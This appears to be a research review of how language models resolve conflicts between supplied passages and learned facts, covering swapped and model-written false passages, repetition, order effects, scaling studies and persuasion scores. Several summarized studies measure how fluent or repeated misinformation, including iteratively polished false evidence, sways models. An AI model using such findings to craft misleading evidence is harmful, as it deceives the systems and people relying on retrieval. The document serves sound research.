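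Swapping the answer leaves the rest of the passage describing the old one. In one passage, Mary Quant replaces Saint Peter at the gates of heaven but is still called the keeper of the "keys to the kingdom". Xie and colleagues describe a text that names London as the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. A model that answers "Washington" may have ignored the passage, or it may have read it closely and noticed the contradiction. The memorization ratio counts both the same way, although noticing the contradiction is what an attentive person would do.

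Better software hasn't removed the problem. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) replaced all repeated mentions and known aliases of the answer, then checked that none remained. Only 202 of 500 Natural Questions items allowed a clean swap. In an audit of 200 accepted swaps from that set and a second one, 13% still didn't read acceptably. In one of the paper's examples, the actress Anne Archer replaces the singer Tami Lynn, but the passage still gives Lynn's birth in 1942 in the Gert Town district of New Orleans. *Faithfulness-QA* doesn't yet adjust pronouns or abbreviations, so a passage can name a woman and then call her "he".

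Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, object that swapping the answer sets a false passage against a correct stored answer, whereas developers mostly retrieve documents to correct stored answers that are wrong or out of date. A model that rejects a false passage might still accept a correct one.

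One way to remove the leftover clues is to replace all the specific details. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced all the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, under rules that kept the timelines and sums consistent. All nine models in the study did worse on the invented versions when the answer depended on the replaced details, by up to 15.7 percentage points on one type of question. They rarely gave the real-world answer, so reciting what they had learned doesn't explain most of the drop. Unfamiliar names alone seem to make a text harder to use, which may also explain some of the stray answers in the 2021 experiment.

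Replacing every detail in a passage so that it describes invented people removes the conflict as well as the clues to the swap, because the model has stored nothing about those people. Xie and colleagues repeated the swap and found that their chat models often kept the stored answer. They preserved the conflict by having a model write a new passage around the false answer.

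## Fluent passages written to support a false answer

In 2023, Xie and colleagues tested eight models: ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM2, and five models with downloadable weights from the Qwen, Llama2 and Vicuna families. They used PopQA and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The same models kept their stored answers when given swapped passages and gave them up when given newly written ones. This contrast still matters, though the scores are mainly of historical interest because all eight models are now more than three years old.

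### How the researchers built the passages

Each trial started from the model's own answer and the background text it had written to support that answer. When asked who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind was, a model might name Demis Hassabis and describe how he founded and led the company. The researchers then picked a different answer of the same type, such as Jeff Dean, and had ChatGPT write a passage arguing for it. For yes-or-no questions, they reversed the answer. ChatGPT wrote these passages for all eight models because, in a pilot with 1,000 cases, models accepted its text as readily as GPT-4's.

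One of the passages gives the capital of the Kingdom of France as Néma, a town in Mauritania. It cites the French government's website and puts the royal palace in Néma. It never mentions Paris, whereas a passage made by replacing "Paris" with "Néma" would have kept details that fit only Paris.

A classifier then checked that each passage implied its answer. The researchers inspected 200 examples by hand and found that the classifier was right on 99% of them. After this filter and the checks on the stored answer, 9,544 of the 14,267 PopQA questions remained for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B.

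When a model's stored answer to a PopQA question was wrong, the researchers used the correct answer as the rival. For example, one model's stored answer named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage argued, correctly, for Otto Preminger. Such cases were common, since GPT-4 answered 49% of PopQA questions wrongly before the checks and Llama2-7B 76%. The published percentages don't measure gullibility because they combine these cases, where following the passage was right, with cases where the passage supported a false answer.

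### Swapped passages against written ones

ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2 were the most likely to keep their stored answers when the researchers swapped only the name in the background text. Llama2-70B and Vicuna-33B kept theirs more often than the 7-billion-parameter models in the same families. The researchers suggest that larger models are more sensitive to sentences that don't fit together.

The models nearly always chose the answer stated in the written passages. When the prompt held only two passages, both supporting that answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4, 15.8% for PaLM2, and below 5% for the other five models. The researchers read 50 cases in which a model had kept its own answer despite a written passage. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, the question depended on common sense, or the question's wording suggested the answer.

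StrategyQA was an exception for some models. Vicuna-7B kept its stored answer 44.9% of the time when given two passages that contradicted it, and Vicuna-33B did so 32.1% of the time. A model can often reason its way to an answer on these questions, which may make a passage easier to ignore.

The prompt told the models to answer from the evidence, so they were following instructions when they chose the stated answer. This was a reading exercise, in the sense used earlier. The same instruction worked much less well with swapped passages, which is the finding that needs explaining.

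Jeripity Venkata argues that coherence also explains why models often ignored the document in the 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues but usually followed it in Xie's, and puts the gap at 49 percentage points. That figure comes from subtracting the 47% of answers that ignored the document in the 2021 study from the 96% that followed it in Xie's. At most 53% of the 2021 answers followed the document, so the gap is at least 43 points. The two studies also tested different kinds of models, fine-tuned T5 readers in 2021 and chat models in Xie's. The comparison within Xie's experiment is better evidence, because only the type of passage changed while the models and the instruction stayed the same.

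### One passage for each side

The researchers then put the model's own background text in the prompt as well, so that each answer had a passage supporting it. ChatGPT's memorization ratio on PopQA rose to 43.0% and GPT-4's to 65.4%. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

The table shows the ratio on PopQA for each mix of passages, where "1 v 2" means one passage supporting the stored answer and two supporting the stated one. Some of the extra passages in the larger sets were human-written Wikipedia text.

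| Model | 0 v 2 | 1 v 2 | 1 v 1 | 2 v 2 | 2 v 1 | 2 v 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% | 99.8% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% | 89.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 32.5% | 52.3% | 63.0% | 80.4% | 99.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 83.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% | 96.0% |
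| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 29.5% | 45.9% | 56.2% | 74.6% | 98.6% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 75.7% | 87.7% | 99.1% |

The rise from 3.7% to 43.0% exaggerates the bias, because adding a second passage would cause most of that change in any reader. A model with no prior belief, choosing at random between two equally good passages, would score 50%. ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B scored below 50%, five models scored between 52% and 58%, and only GPT-4 scored well above 50%.

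A model that weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule would choose its stored answer much more than 50% of the time. If two equally reliable sources contradict each other, their effects on the odds cancel and the model is left with its prior. Since the prior favours the stored answer, returning to that answer would be correct. GPT-4 came closest to this on the best-known subjects, where it chose the stored answer about 80% of the time. The researchers count this as stronger confirmation bias, but a model with a firmer prior should choose the stored answer more often when the evidence is balanced.

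The uneven mixes give a better test of whether stored knowledge matters beyond the number of passages on each side. If only the number mattered, the stored and stated answers would win equally often when outnumbered two to one. With GPT-4, the stored answer won 50.3% of the time when outnumbered, and the stated answer won 9.0%. For ChatGPT the figures were 30.0% and 13.8%. Overall, the stored answer did better when outnumbered in six of the eight models, though only slightly in Vicuna-7B, while the stated answer did better in PaLM2 and Llama2-70B.

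The design may have added to this lean, because the consistency check removed questions where the supporting text failed to persuade the model but not questions where the contrary text failed to.

The best evidence that stored knowledge matters comes from a test that gave ChatGPT one passage supporting the answer it had learned and one supporting a contrary answer. The researchers then cut one of the passages down to its bare answer. When they shortened the contrary passage, ChatGPT's choice of the contrary answer fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. When they shortened the supporting passage, its choice of the learned answer barely changed, from 42.7% to 43.9%. ChatGPT always saw one text for each answer, so the number of passages can't explain the difference. It relied on a passage's argument only when the answer contradicted what it had learned, which is reasonable, since a more likely claim needs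 less support.

Tests on newer models have found a similar bias, but they measure different things. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), supporting evidence raised models' confidence in an answer, while conflicting evidence had no statistically significant effect on it. *DERELAB* (2026) tests conclusions that later information can overturn. Bias towards the earlier conclusion was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. GPT-5.1 correctly changed a "yes" to a "no" only 3.5% of the time, but the bias was small in Gemma-4-12B, and extended thinking reduced it in Qwen3-32B. The result shows slowness to revise more than attachment to stored knowledge, because these conclusions are not facts learned in training.

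Jeripity Venkata's experiment from 2026 is closer to Xie's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed a contradicting sentence 99.1% and 98.4% of the time when it stood alone, and 85.1% and 84.0% of the time when the conversation already contained their own answer. So a bare statement of a model's own answer in the context still makes the model less likely to switch, but by far less than one-against-one results from 2023 would suggest. The prompt introduced the sentence as a new source that disagreed, which may have made the models more likely to switch.

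### When several passages agree

In Xie's table, models give the answer they learned in training more often as the share of passages supporting it grows. This is reasonable only if the passages are independent.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. The study gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables about invented people, buildings and events, so the models had no stored answers. By default, the models preferred a table from a government agency to one from a social media user. Showing the social media table twice, under two usernames, moved the models towards it by about 34 percentage points on average. Showing it twice under the same username moved them by about 30 points, although this added no new source. Naming both users above a single table moved them by only 6 points.

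Rewording a text can have a similar effect. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on 62.9% of questions when the documents were distinct and on 69.8% when they were paraphrases of a single document. The other models showed the same pattern. However, a GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were ordinary web text, so clearer prose may account for some of the difference. When Llama did change its answer, it took fewer distinct documents (1.27 on average) than paraphrases (1.67). When the prompt already contained a document on each side, repetition mattered less, and distinct documents affected Llama more than paraphrases did.

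Stored knowledge limits how much copies of a report can sway a model. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked models to judge claims true or false after reading news reports. When the lies were about invented people, showing three identical reprints instead of one report raised acceptance from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both fairly small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rose from 64% to 76%, which wasn't statistically significant, and fell to zero when a note explained that the reports were reprints of one story.

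With no report, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% of lies about facts the models knew. It accepted 16% with three copies of a report and 31% with three differently worded reports. In the same conditions, it accepted true updates to known facts at similar rates of 6%, 11% and 41%, so stored knowledge led it to reject corrections as well as lies.

### Order and irrelevant text

The order of the passages can matter more than which answer the model has stored. Given one passage supporting its stored answer and one contradicting it, Llama2-7B favoured whichever came last. Its memorization ratio on PopQA was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the contrary one did. PaLM2 also favoured the last passage, with ratios of 38.6% and 72.2%. ChatGPT leaned slightly towards the earlier passage, and GPT-4's ratio changed by less than two points. Llama2-7B's ratio of 58.4% in random order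 is an average of its strong preferences for the last passage in each order, not evidence of a mild preference for the stored answer.

The effect of order isn't consistent across tasks, though. On StrategyQA, order hardly affected Llama2-7B, while ChatGPT's ratio was 59.5% when the supporting passage came first and 42.2% when the contrary one did.

Later studies don't agree on a direction either. According to *MillStone* (2025), ConflictBank, a large collection of conflicting claims, shows that larger models favour later evidence. Naphade found an advantage for earlier evidence, as did Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, which looked at summaries of conflicting documents. For Llama-3.1-8B, they estimated that the first document contributed 69.0% of a summary when the documents described different people or things with the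 same name. If a study always puts the contrary passage in the same place, a preference for position may therefore look like a preference about content.

Xie and colleagues also tested models with irrelevant passages that search software had ranked close to the question although they weren't about its subject. With only three such passages, ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 83.5% of the time and its stored answer, which it had given without any documents, only 5.9%. It may have taken literally the instruction to use the evidence. Llama2-7B chose an answer from the irrelevant text 94.3% of the time.

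When the prompt also held a supporting and a contrary passage, ChatGPT almost always ignored the irrelevant text. Llama2-7B was less reliable, choosing an irrelevant answer 2.6% of the time with one irrelevant passage and 13.1% with three.

### What "coherence" changes

Xie and colleagues attribute the success of the written passages to coherence. The details of a written passage do fit the stated answer better than those of a swapped one, but the written passage may also be longer, repeat the answer more often, state it more directly and sound more certain. Comparing the two kinds of passage doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

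ChatGPT tended to choose the longer of two passages, particularly on StrategyQA, where a longer passage usually contains more steps of reasoning. Length alone probably isn't the cause. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested models on questions about pictures and found that a single persuasive paragraph sharply lowered accuracy, which stayed close to 100% with neutral paragraphs of similar length. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) held the length of one model's message to another constant and found that repetition can still persuade.

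Whether a passage connects its facts also matters. The researchers split the evidence that ChatGPT had relied on in StrategyQA into separate facts, which kept the content the same but meant ChatGPT had to combine them. ChatGPT then switched to the opposing passage, which was left whole, in 38.2% of cases.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied style and directness in real web pages. They collected controversial questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and paragraphs arguing for each answer. A model read one "yes" paragraph and one "no" paragraph, in both orders, and answered using only those texts. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its contests, counting each order separately, in which the model gave the answer that paragraph argued for.

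The researchers then had a model edit the paragraphs and measured the change in win rate, using the added words "Thanks for reading!" as a control. Adding scientific references, extra information or a more confident tone had no effect or lowered the win rate. The win rate rose substantially when the paragraph opened with a sentence saying the text was about the question, or when an added sentence made the paragraph's answer obvious. Across unedited paragraphs, similarity to the question also predicted the win rate for every model except GPT-4, which was compared on only 38 paragraphs.

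These results suggest that some of what looks like an effect of coherence comes from how directly a passage answers the question. The Néma passage names the capital in its first sentence, in almost the words of the question. A swapped Wikipedia passage may mention the new name only once, in a sentence about something else. But Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023 on disputed questions, where a model may have no firm stored answer to overcome, so their result on confident tone may not hold for a settled fact.

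Fluent false evidence still affects newer models. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, had GPT-4.1 distort news stories into false claims and draft evidence for them. Over several rounds, GPT-4.1 then checked this evidence for conflicts with well-known facts and rewrote it to remove them. GPT-5 rated its belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

| False claims | No evidence | Evidence from round 1 | Evidence from round 3 |
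|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious falsehoods | 1.19 | 2.39 | 2.86 |
| Subtle distortions | 1.94 | 3.57 | 3.91 |

Rewriting the drafts to fit known facts better produced about 28% of the total rise for obvious falsehoods and 17% for subtle distortions. Most of the rise came from the first drafts. Evidence made by an earlier method had barely moved GPT-5's ratings, so the first drafts must have been more persuasive for some reason other than polish, but the experiment doesn't isolate that reason.

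Models can still answer wrongly when the prompt includes genuine evidence alongside the false text. Yang and colleagues paired real evidence with misinformation that GPT-5 had written in a matching style, on questions drawn partly from scientific research. GPT-5 gave the correct answer 61.5% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6%. Some errors may reflect the difficulty of the questions.

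In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, there was near-total compliance with a single sentence such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter", which has no supporting detail or argument. When there is only one text, it seems to be enough that the text states the answer directly and contains nothing that clashes with it, and a swapped passage fails because its other details point back to the old answer. Detail counts for more when two texts compete, since ChatGPT rarely chose a bare stated answer over a full passage supporting the answer it had learned.

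## One contradicting sentence, tested across model sizes

The simplest conflicting prompt is a single false sentence followed by a question, such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then "What is the capital of Poland?" It contains neither the details pointing to Warsaw that would remain in a swapped passage nor the argument for London that a written passage would include. The prompt also takes so little compute that researchers can run it thousands of times on dozens of models, which makes it a good way to test whether larger models are more likely to answer from what they learned.

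Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired each country with every other country's capital, which gave 62,992 prompts. They let the model write a sentence and checked which city it named. They tested two older model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same public collection of text, so the researchers could count how often each country and city appears in it.

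The more often the training text mentioned a country, the more often the model gave its real capital. Models were also less likely to give the false capital when it was a well-known city such as Beijing than when it was an obscure one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. This is the opposite of the 2021 result, in which T5 readers were more likely to give a replacement name if it was famous. One possible reason is that a model has learned that Beijing is the capital of China, so a sentence naming it as another country's capital contradicts two learned facts, whereas the model may have learned almost nothing about Palikir.

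Larger models gave the real capital more often, first for the most frequently mentioned countries and then, as size increased, for rarer ones. But the largest model that Yu and colleagues tested had 2.8 billion parameters. Many replies gave neither the real capital nor the one stated in the prompt. Pythia-1.4B gave the real capital 43% of the time, the stated one 26%, and something else 31%.

### The same test on 31 models

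In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models and added five kinds of fact: athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters and founders, and countries' official languages. Besides GPT-2 and Pythia, they tested two recent families, Qwen3 and Ministral-3, in base and post-trained versions.

Across all the models and kinds of fact, the Spearman correlation between a model's size and its share of stored answers was +0.53. A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it doesn't measure how much the share rises with size. It would be +1 if every larger model gave a higher share of stored answers than every smaller one, and 0 if size and share were unrelated.

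The table shows how often each model gave the real capital after the prompt had named a false one. Each figure is an average over ten equal groups of countries.

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Real capital given, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.12, 0.36, 0.77, 1.5 | 5%, 7%, 13%, 31% |
| Pythia | 0.16, 0.41, 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 3%, 10%, 15%, 39%, 64%, 34%, 44% |
| Qwen3-Base | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 14%, 13%, 21%, 23%, 28% |
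| Qwen3, post-trained | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 3%, 4%, 12%, 29%, 1%, 12% |
| Ministral-3 Base | 3, 8, 14 | 30%, 43%, 67% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | 3, 8, 14 | 87%, 88%, 89% |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | 3, 8, 14 | 8%, 30%, 60% |

In Pythia, the share rises steadily up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size in the 2023 study, and then falls by almost half. The correlation for Pythia on capitals is still +0.82 because only the largest models show the drop. The post-trained Qwen3 models show a similar rise and fall. Differences between families are larger than most differences between sizes. At 14 billion parameters, Ministral-3 Instruct gave the real capital 89% of the time, while post-trained Qwen3 gave it 1% of the time.

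Some of the correlations within families are based on very few models. Ministral-3 has three sizes per version, and a ranking of three models without ties can only give a correlation of −1, −0.5, +0.5 or +1. In Pythia, the trend reverses on company headquarters, with a correlation of −0.56.

### Knowing more, or holding on harder

As with the T5 readers, larger models may give more stored answers because a contradicting prompt is less likely to change their answers, or only because they have learned more facts. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked for the same facts without a contradiction, the share of right answers rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest, and from 28% to 64% across the Qwen3-Base models. Small models therefore often hadn't learned the fact that the prompt contradicted, as with the book-author questions.

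The correlations suggest that larger models' extra knowledge explains part of the size effect. Models with 1.4 billion parameters already know most of the official languages and capitals, and for these facts the correlations between model size and stored answers are +0.43 and +0.48. Small models know much less about the other four kinds of fact, where the correlations are between +0.77 and +0.81.

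Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, reduced this problem by testing each model only on facts it appeared to know. For example, they asked whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. They kept the fact if the model answered both questions correctly. Then they put a false statement before each question and counted the model as following the statement only if both answers changed. They tested 16 models with roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters.

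Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the false statements less often than smaller ones, but the post-trained Qwen3 models followed them often at every size. So in two of the three families, size seems to increase resistance even on facts the models know. However, the filter for known facts is weak, because a model that answers "yes" or "no" at random gets both questions right a quarter of the time. Some of the facts that small models "knew" may therefore have been lucky guesses, which a false statement could easily overturn.

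### Countries that models read about more often

The earlier finding about frequently mentioned countries held in only 17 of the 31 models. Fouilhé and colleagues sorted countries by how often their names occur in a mixed collection of texts. They counted a model as supporting the finding if the correlation between frequency and stored answers was at least +0.3 and the share of stored answers was at least 5 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the least frequent tenth. In Pythia-12B, one of the 17, the share of answers that gave the real capital rose from 11% for the least mentioned countries to 75% for the most mentioned.

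Several of the failures aren't informative. GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-14B almost never gave the real capital, so frequency could make little difference, and Ministral-3 Instruct 14B gave it for nearly all countries outside the rarest group. Qwen3-32B is a better counterexample because it gave the real capital 11% of the time for the rarest countries and 9% for the most frequent.

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. Qwen3's developers report training it on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 120 times as many as Pythia, so it may have learned the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries well. Alternatively, how often a country appears in the researchers' texts may not match how often it appears in Qwen3's training data, which isn't public. If Qwen3-32B did learn all the capitals well, it usually didn't use that knowledge in this test, since it rarely gave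 any country's real capital.

### Post-training pulls in both directions

The effect of post-training varied by model. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it lowered the share of stored answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. In Ministral-3 Reasoning, a version trained to work through problems before answering, it lowered the share by 5 points.

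These averages combine very different results across model sizes. For facts about book authors, post-training lowered Qwen3-8B's share of stored answers by 59.8 points but raised Qwen3-14B's by 7.2. On the same facts, Ministral-3 Instruct gained 61.6 points at 8 billion parameters and lost 3.4 at 3 billion.

The test also put the post-trained models in an unfamiliar situation. Developers usually train chat models on conversations with special markers around each message, but Fouilhé and colleagues left these markers out so that every model would see the same text. They also cut replies off after ten tokens, which left reasoning models no room to reason. The results show how post-training changes the way a model continues raw text, and people chatting with the same models might see something different.

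Du and colleagues found that post-trained models were generally less likely than base models to follow false statements. The main exception was again a Qwen model, Qwen3-8B, whose post-trained version followed the statements about 18 points more often.

### Rewording the question

Fouilhé and colleagues tried five ways of asking for the capital after the same false sentence. One was the original question, and another left out the question and had the model complete "The capital of Poland is". The other three began "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

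According to the paper's abstract, rewording can change the share of stored answers by up to 80 percentage points, but the full results include a change of 95 points. Qwen3-14B never preferred the real capital in a sample of 2,000 prompts with the original question, but preferred it 95% of the time with the "Of course" wording. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 2.1% to 95.2%.

Qwen3-14B appears to follow its context completely in the results for the original question, but almost never in the "Of course" results. This is probably because "of course" usually comes before something well known in the text language models learn from, so the phrase makes the familiar capital a more natural continuation. That explanation would have little to do with whether the model treats the sentence about London as true.

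Among the Pythia models, sensitivity to wording grew with size. The range across wordings was 22.6 points in the smallest model and 89.8 points in the largest, so testing only one wording is an especially poor way to judge a larger model. In GPT-2 the range never exceeded 16.4 points.

### Adding text around the sentence

When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the same answer, all 31 models gave that answer more often, with a median increase of 19 points. This fits the earlier results on written passages. The longer passage also nearly removed the effect of model size in some families. In Qwen3-Base, the context-following rate with the single sentence fell from 89% at 0.6 billion parameters to 40% at 14 billion, while the rates with the passage were 95% and 96%.

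Text unrelated to the question can have an equally large effect. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's preference for the stated capital from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same text often lowered the preference, by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and 38.8 in Ministral-3 Base 3B.

In Pythia-2.8B, putting the plant text between the false sentence and the question strengthened the false sentence's effect, although the added distance might be expected to weaken it. When the plant text came first and the false sentence came directly before the question, the model preferred the stated capital only 40.7% of the time. The reason isn't clear, but a model's response to a search result may depend partly on unrelated text around it.

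Two smaller experiments with Pythia suggest that much of what looks like following the context is copying. Stating the false sentence twice raised the preference for the false capital to between 85% and 97% at every size, although the second copy adds no evidence. The researchers also changed the sentence to say that the capital is *not* London. A model that understood this would have no reason to prefer London to Warsaw. Pythia-160M still preferred the named city 97% of the time, compared with 96% without the "not". For Pythia-12B, adding "not" lowered the preference from 51% to 9%. The smallest model's high score therefore reflects a tendency to repeat a city it has just seen, and larger models follow the context less partly because they interpret the sentence better.

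### The memo trap

A different test of the size effect came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks. One of them, the memo trap, submitted by Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu, asks a model to give a well-known phrase a new ending. For example, one prompt asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", and the model chooses between "heavy" and the familiar "fonder".

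The memo trap is clearer than the Poland prompt because its instruction determines the right answer. In a check, people agreed with the intended answers every time. The conflict is also different, because the model has to avoid repeating a phrase it has memorised, and the prompt contains no false claim.

In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as training computation increased. GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model and worse than random guessing. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to larger models relying more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. They also point out a weakness in the task, since a model that chose "fonder" could have been starting a longer ending that finishes with "heavy".

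Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the task on Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much computation as the largest model in the contest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
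| With one worked example | 55.1% | 53.1% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| With the same example, reasoned step by step | 4.5% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 82.5% |

With the instruction alone, accuracy fell as models got larger and then partly recovered, though the largest model still scored below the smallest. Wei and colleagues speculate that small models guess because they can neither recite the phrase nor follow the instruction, that medium-sized models can recite the phrase but not hold it back, and that the largest models begin to do both.

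The worked examples matter more for everyday use. One example raised the 62-billion-parameter model from 31.0% to 69.7%, and written-out reasoning raised it to 90.4%, so the model could hold back the phrase but often didn't when given only the instruction. With written-out reasoning, models had to write the answer themselves, and the smallest model fell to 4.5%, probably because it couldn't reason in steps.

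Among the newer models tested in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on this test when they reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse once it used extended reasoning, though its accuracy then held steady as the reasoning grew longer. More reasoning helps many models on tasks like this, but not reliably.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) separates size from memory more directly. It tested nine models on well-known riddles and on altered versions to which the usual answer no longer applied, and measured how closely each model could reproduce the original riddles word for word. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. For each standard deviation of better recall, the odds of solving the altered riddle fell by about 24%. The analysis allowed for differences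 between models, so the result isn't only due to some models being worse at riddles. It suggests that how well a model has memorised a particular text matters, whatever the model's size.

### What "larger models are more stubborn" means

Larger models usually know more and follow instructions better. When the prompt contradicts what the model knows, the first advantage favors the learned answer and the second favors the prompt, so the effect of size depends on which one the task relies on more.

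Larger models can be worse at using a familiar word or symbol in a new way. In Redefine, another contest task, the prompt sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit. PaLM's accuracy fell from 71.5% at 1 billion parameters to 44.1% at 540 billion. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) found the same decline with redefined physical constants and units of measurement, and that larger models were more confident in their wrong answers.

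But *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports the opposite trend. In its tests, models saw worked examples with the labels reversed, such as every favourable film review marked "negative". Larger models were better at picking up the reversed meaning. The difference may come from the examples, which show a model how to use the new meaning, while Redefine only states it. PaLM's results support this explanation. With one worked example, its accuracy on Redefine was between 65% and 69% at every size.

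Larger models can also alter what they are supposed to preserve. *When Less is More* (2026) trained models to compress a text into a short code from which another model rebuilds it. If the text said that Einstein was born in France, the rebuilt version sometimes said Germany. At the lightest compression, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model preserved 84% of such altered facts and the 32-billion one 74%. The researchers attribute this to the larger models' stored knowledge. But accuracy also fell, from 87% to 60%, on questions about ordinary web pages with no planted falsehoods, so much of the loss may come from larger models paraphrasing more freely.

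*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested nine open-weight models in four languages on writing sentences from supplied data, and found that the larger models were generally more faithful to the data. False data lowered faithfulness scores by only 0.049 points, about 1% of the scale. Another language model assigned these scores, and when a different judge scored the same texts, the drop was 0.177. The judges also gave true statements slightly higher scores than human readers did, so even the smaller drop may not be real.

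The largest commercial models are the hardest to fit into a simple trend. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are presumably far bigger than anything in the 31-model study, yet both nearly always followed a single contradicting sentence in Jeripity Venkata's test. A very large model can therefore answer against a fact it has learned after reading one sentence. Many of the facts tested were obscure, though, so the results don't show that either model would name London as the capital of Poland.

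## Which facts resist contradiction

A context-following rate is an average over many facts. A model that gives the answer stated in the prompt 85% of the time may still fail to do so on the facts it has learned best. To identify these facts, researchers score each question separately and look for what predicts the score, such as how famous the subject is, the model's confidence, or how often the fact changes.

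### Scoring one question at a time

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores based on how a model spreads its probability over possible answers. The persuasion score measures how far one context c moves the answers to one question q:

persuasion(c, q) = sum over answers a of P(a | c, q) × ln[P(a | c, q) ÷ P(a | q)]

P(a | c, q) is the probability of answer a when context c precedes question q. The baseline, P(a | q), is the average of that probability over all the contexts in the experiment. Nearly all of those contexts are about something else, so the baseline is close to the model's usual answer. The score is in nats, a unit of information, and is zero if the context changes nothing.

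The susceptibility score belongs to the question. It averages the persuasion scores of all the contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

susceptibility(q) = sum over contexts c of P(c) × persuasion(c, q)

Suppose a model's baseline for the capital of Poland is 95% Warsaw and 5% London, and a false sentence moves it to 60% and 40%. The persuasion score is 0.6 × ln(0.60/0.95) + 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.05), or about 0.56 nats. Warsaw is still the most likely answer, so the memorization ratio would show no effect. Now suppose the baseline for Micronesia is 55% Palikir and 45% Kolonia, another town there, and a sentence naming Kolonia reverses the two figures. The most likely answer changes, so the ratio would treat the prompt as having overridden the model's answer, but the persuasion score is only 0.02 nats because the model barely preferred Palikir to begin with.

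Unlike the ratio, the scores also work when a text supports the stored answer or has nothing to do with the question. But they don't show the direction of a change. A true sentence that raises the probability of Warsaw from 60% to 95% scores 0.33 nats, so a high score doesn't mean a model is easily misled.

Du and colleagues computed the scores for six Pythia models on 122 kinds of question. For each kind they used 50 real names, 50 names invented by GPT-4, and six short statements about each name. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was only −0.23. Names that often appeared with their answers rarely had high scores, while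 the others could score high or low.

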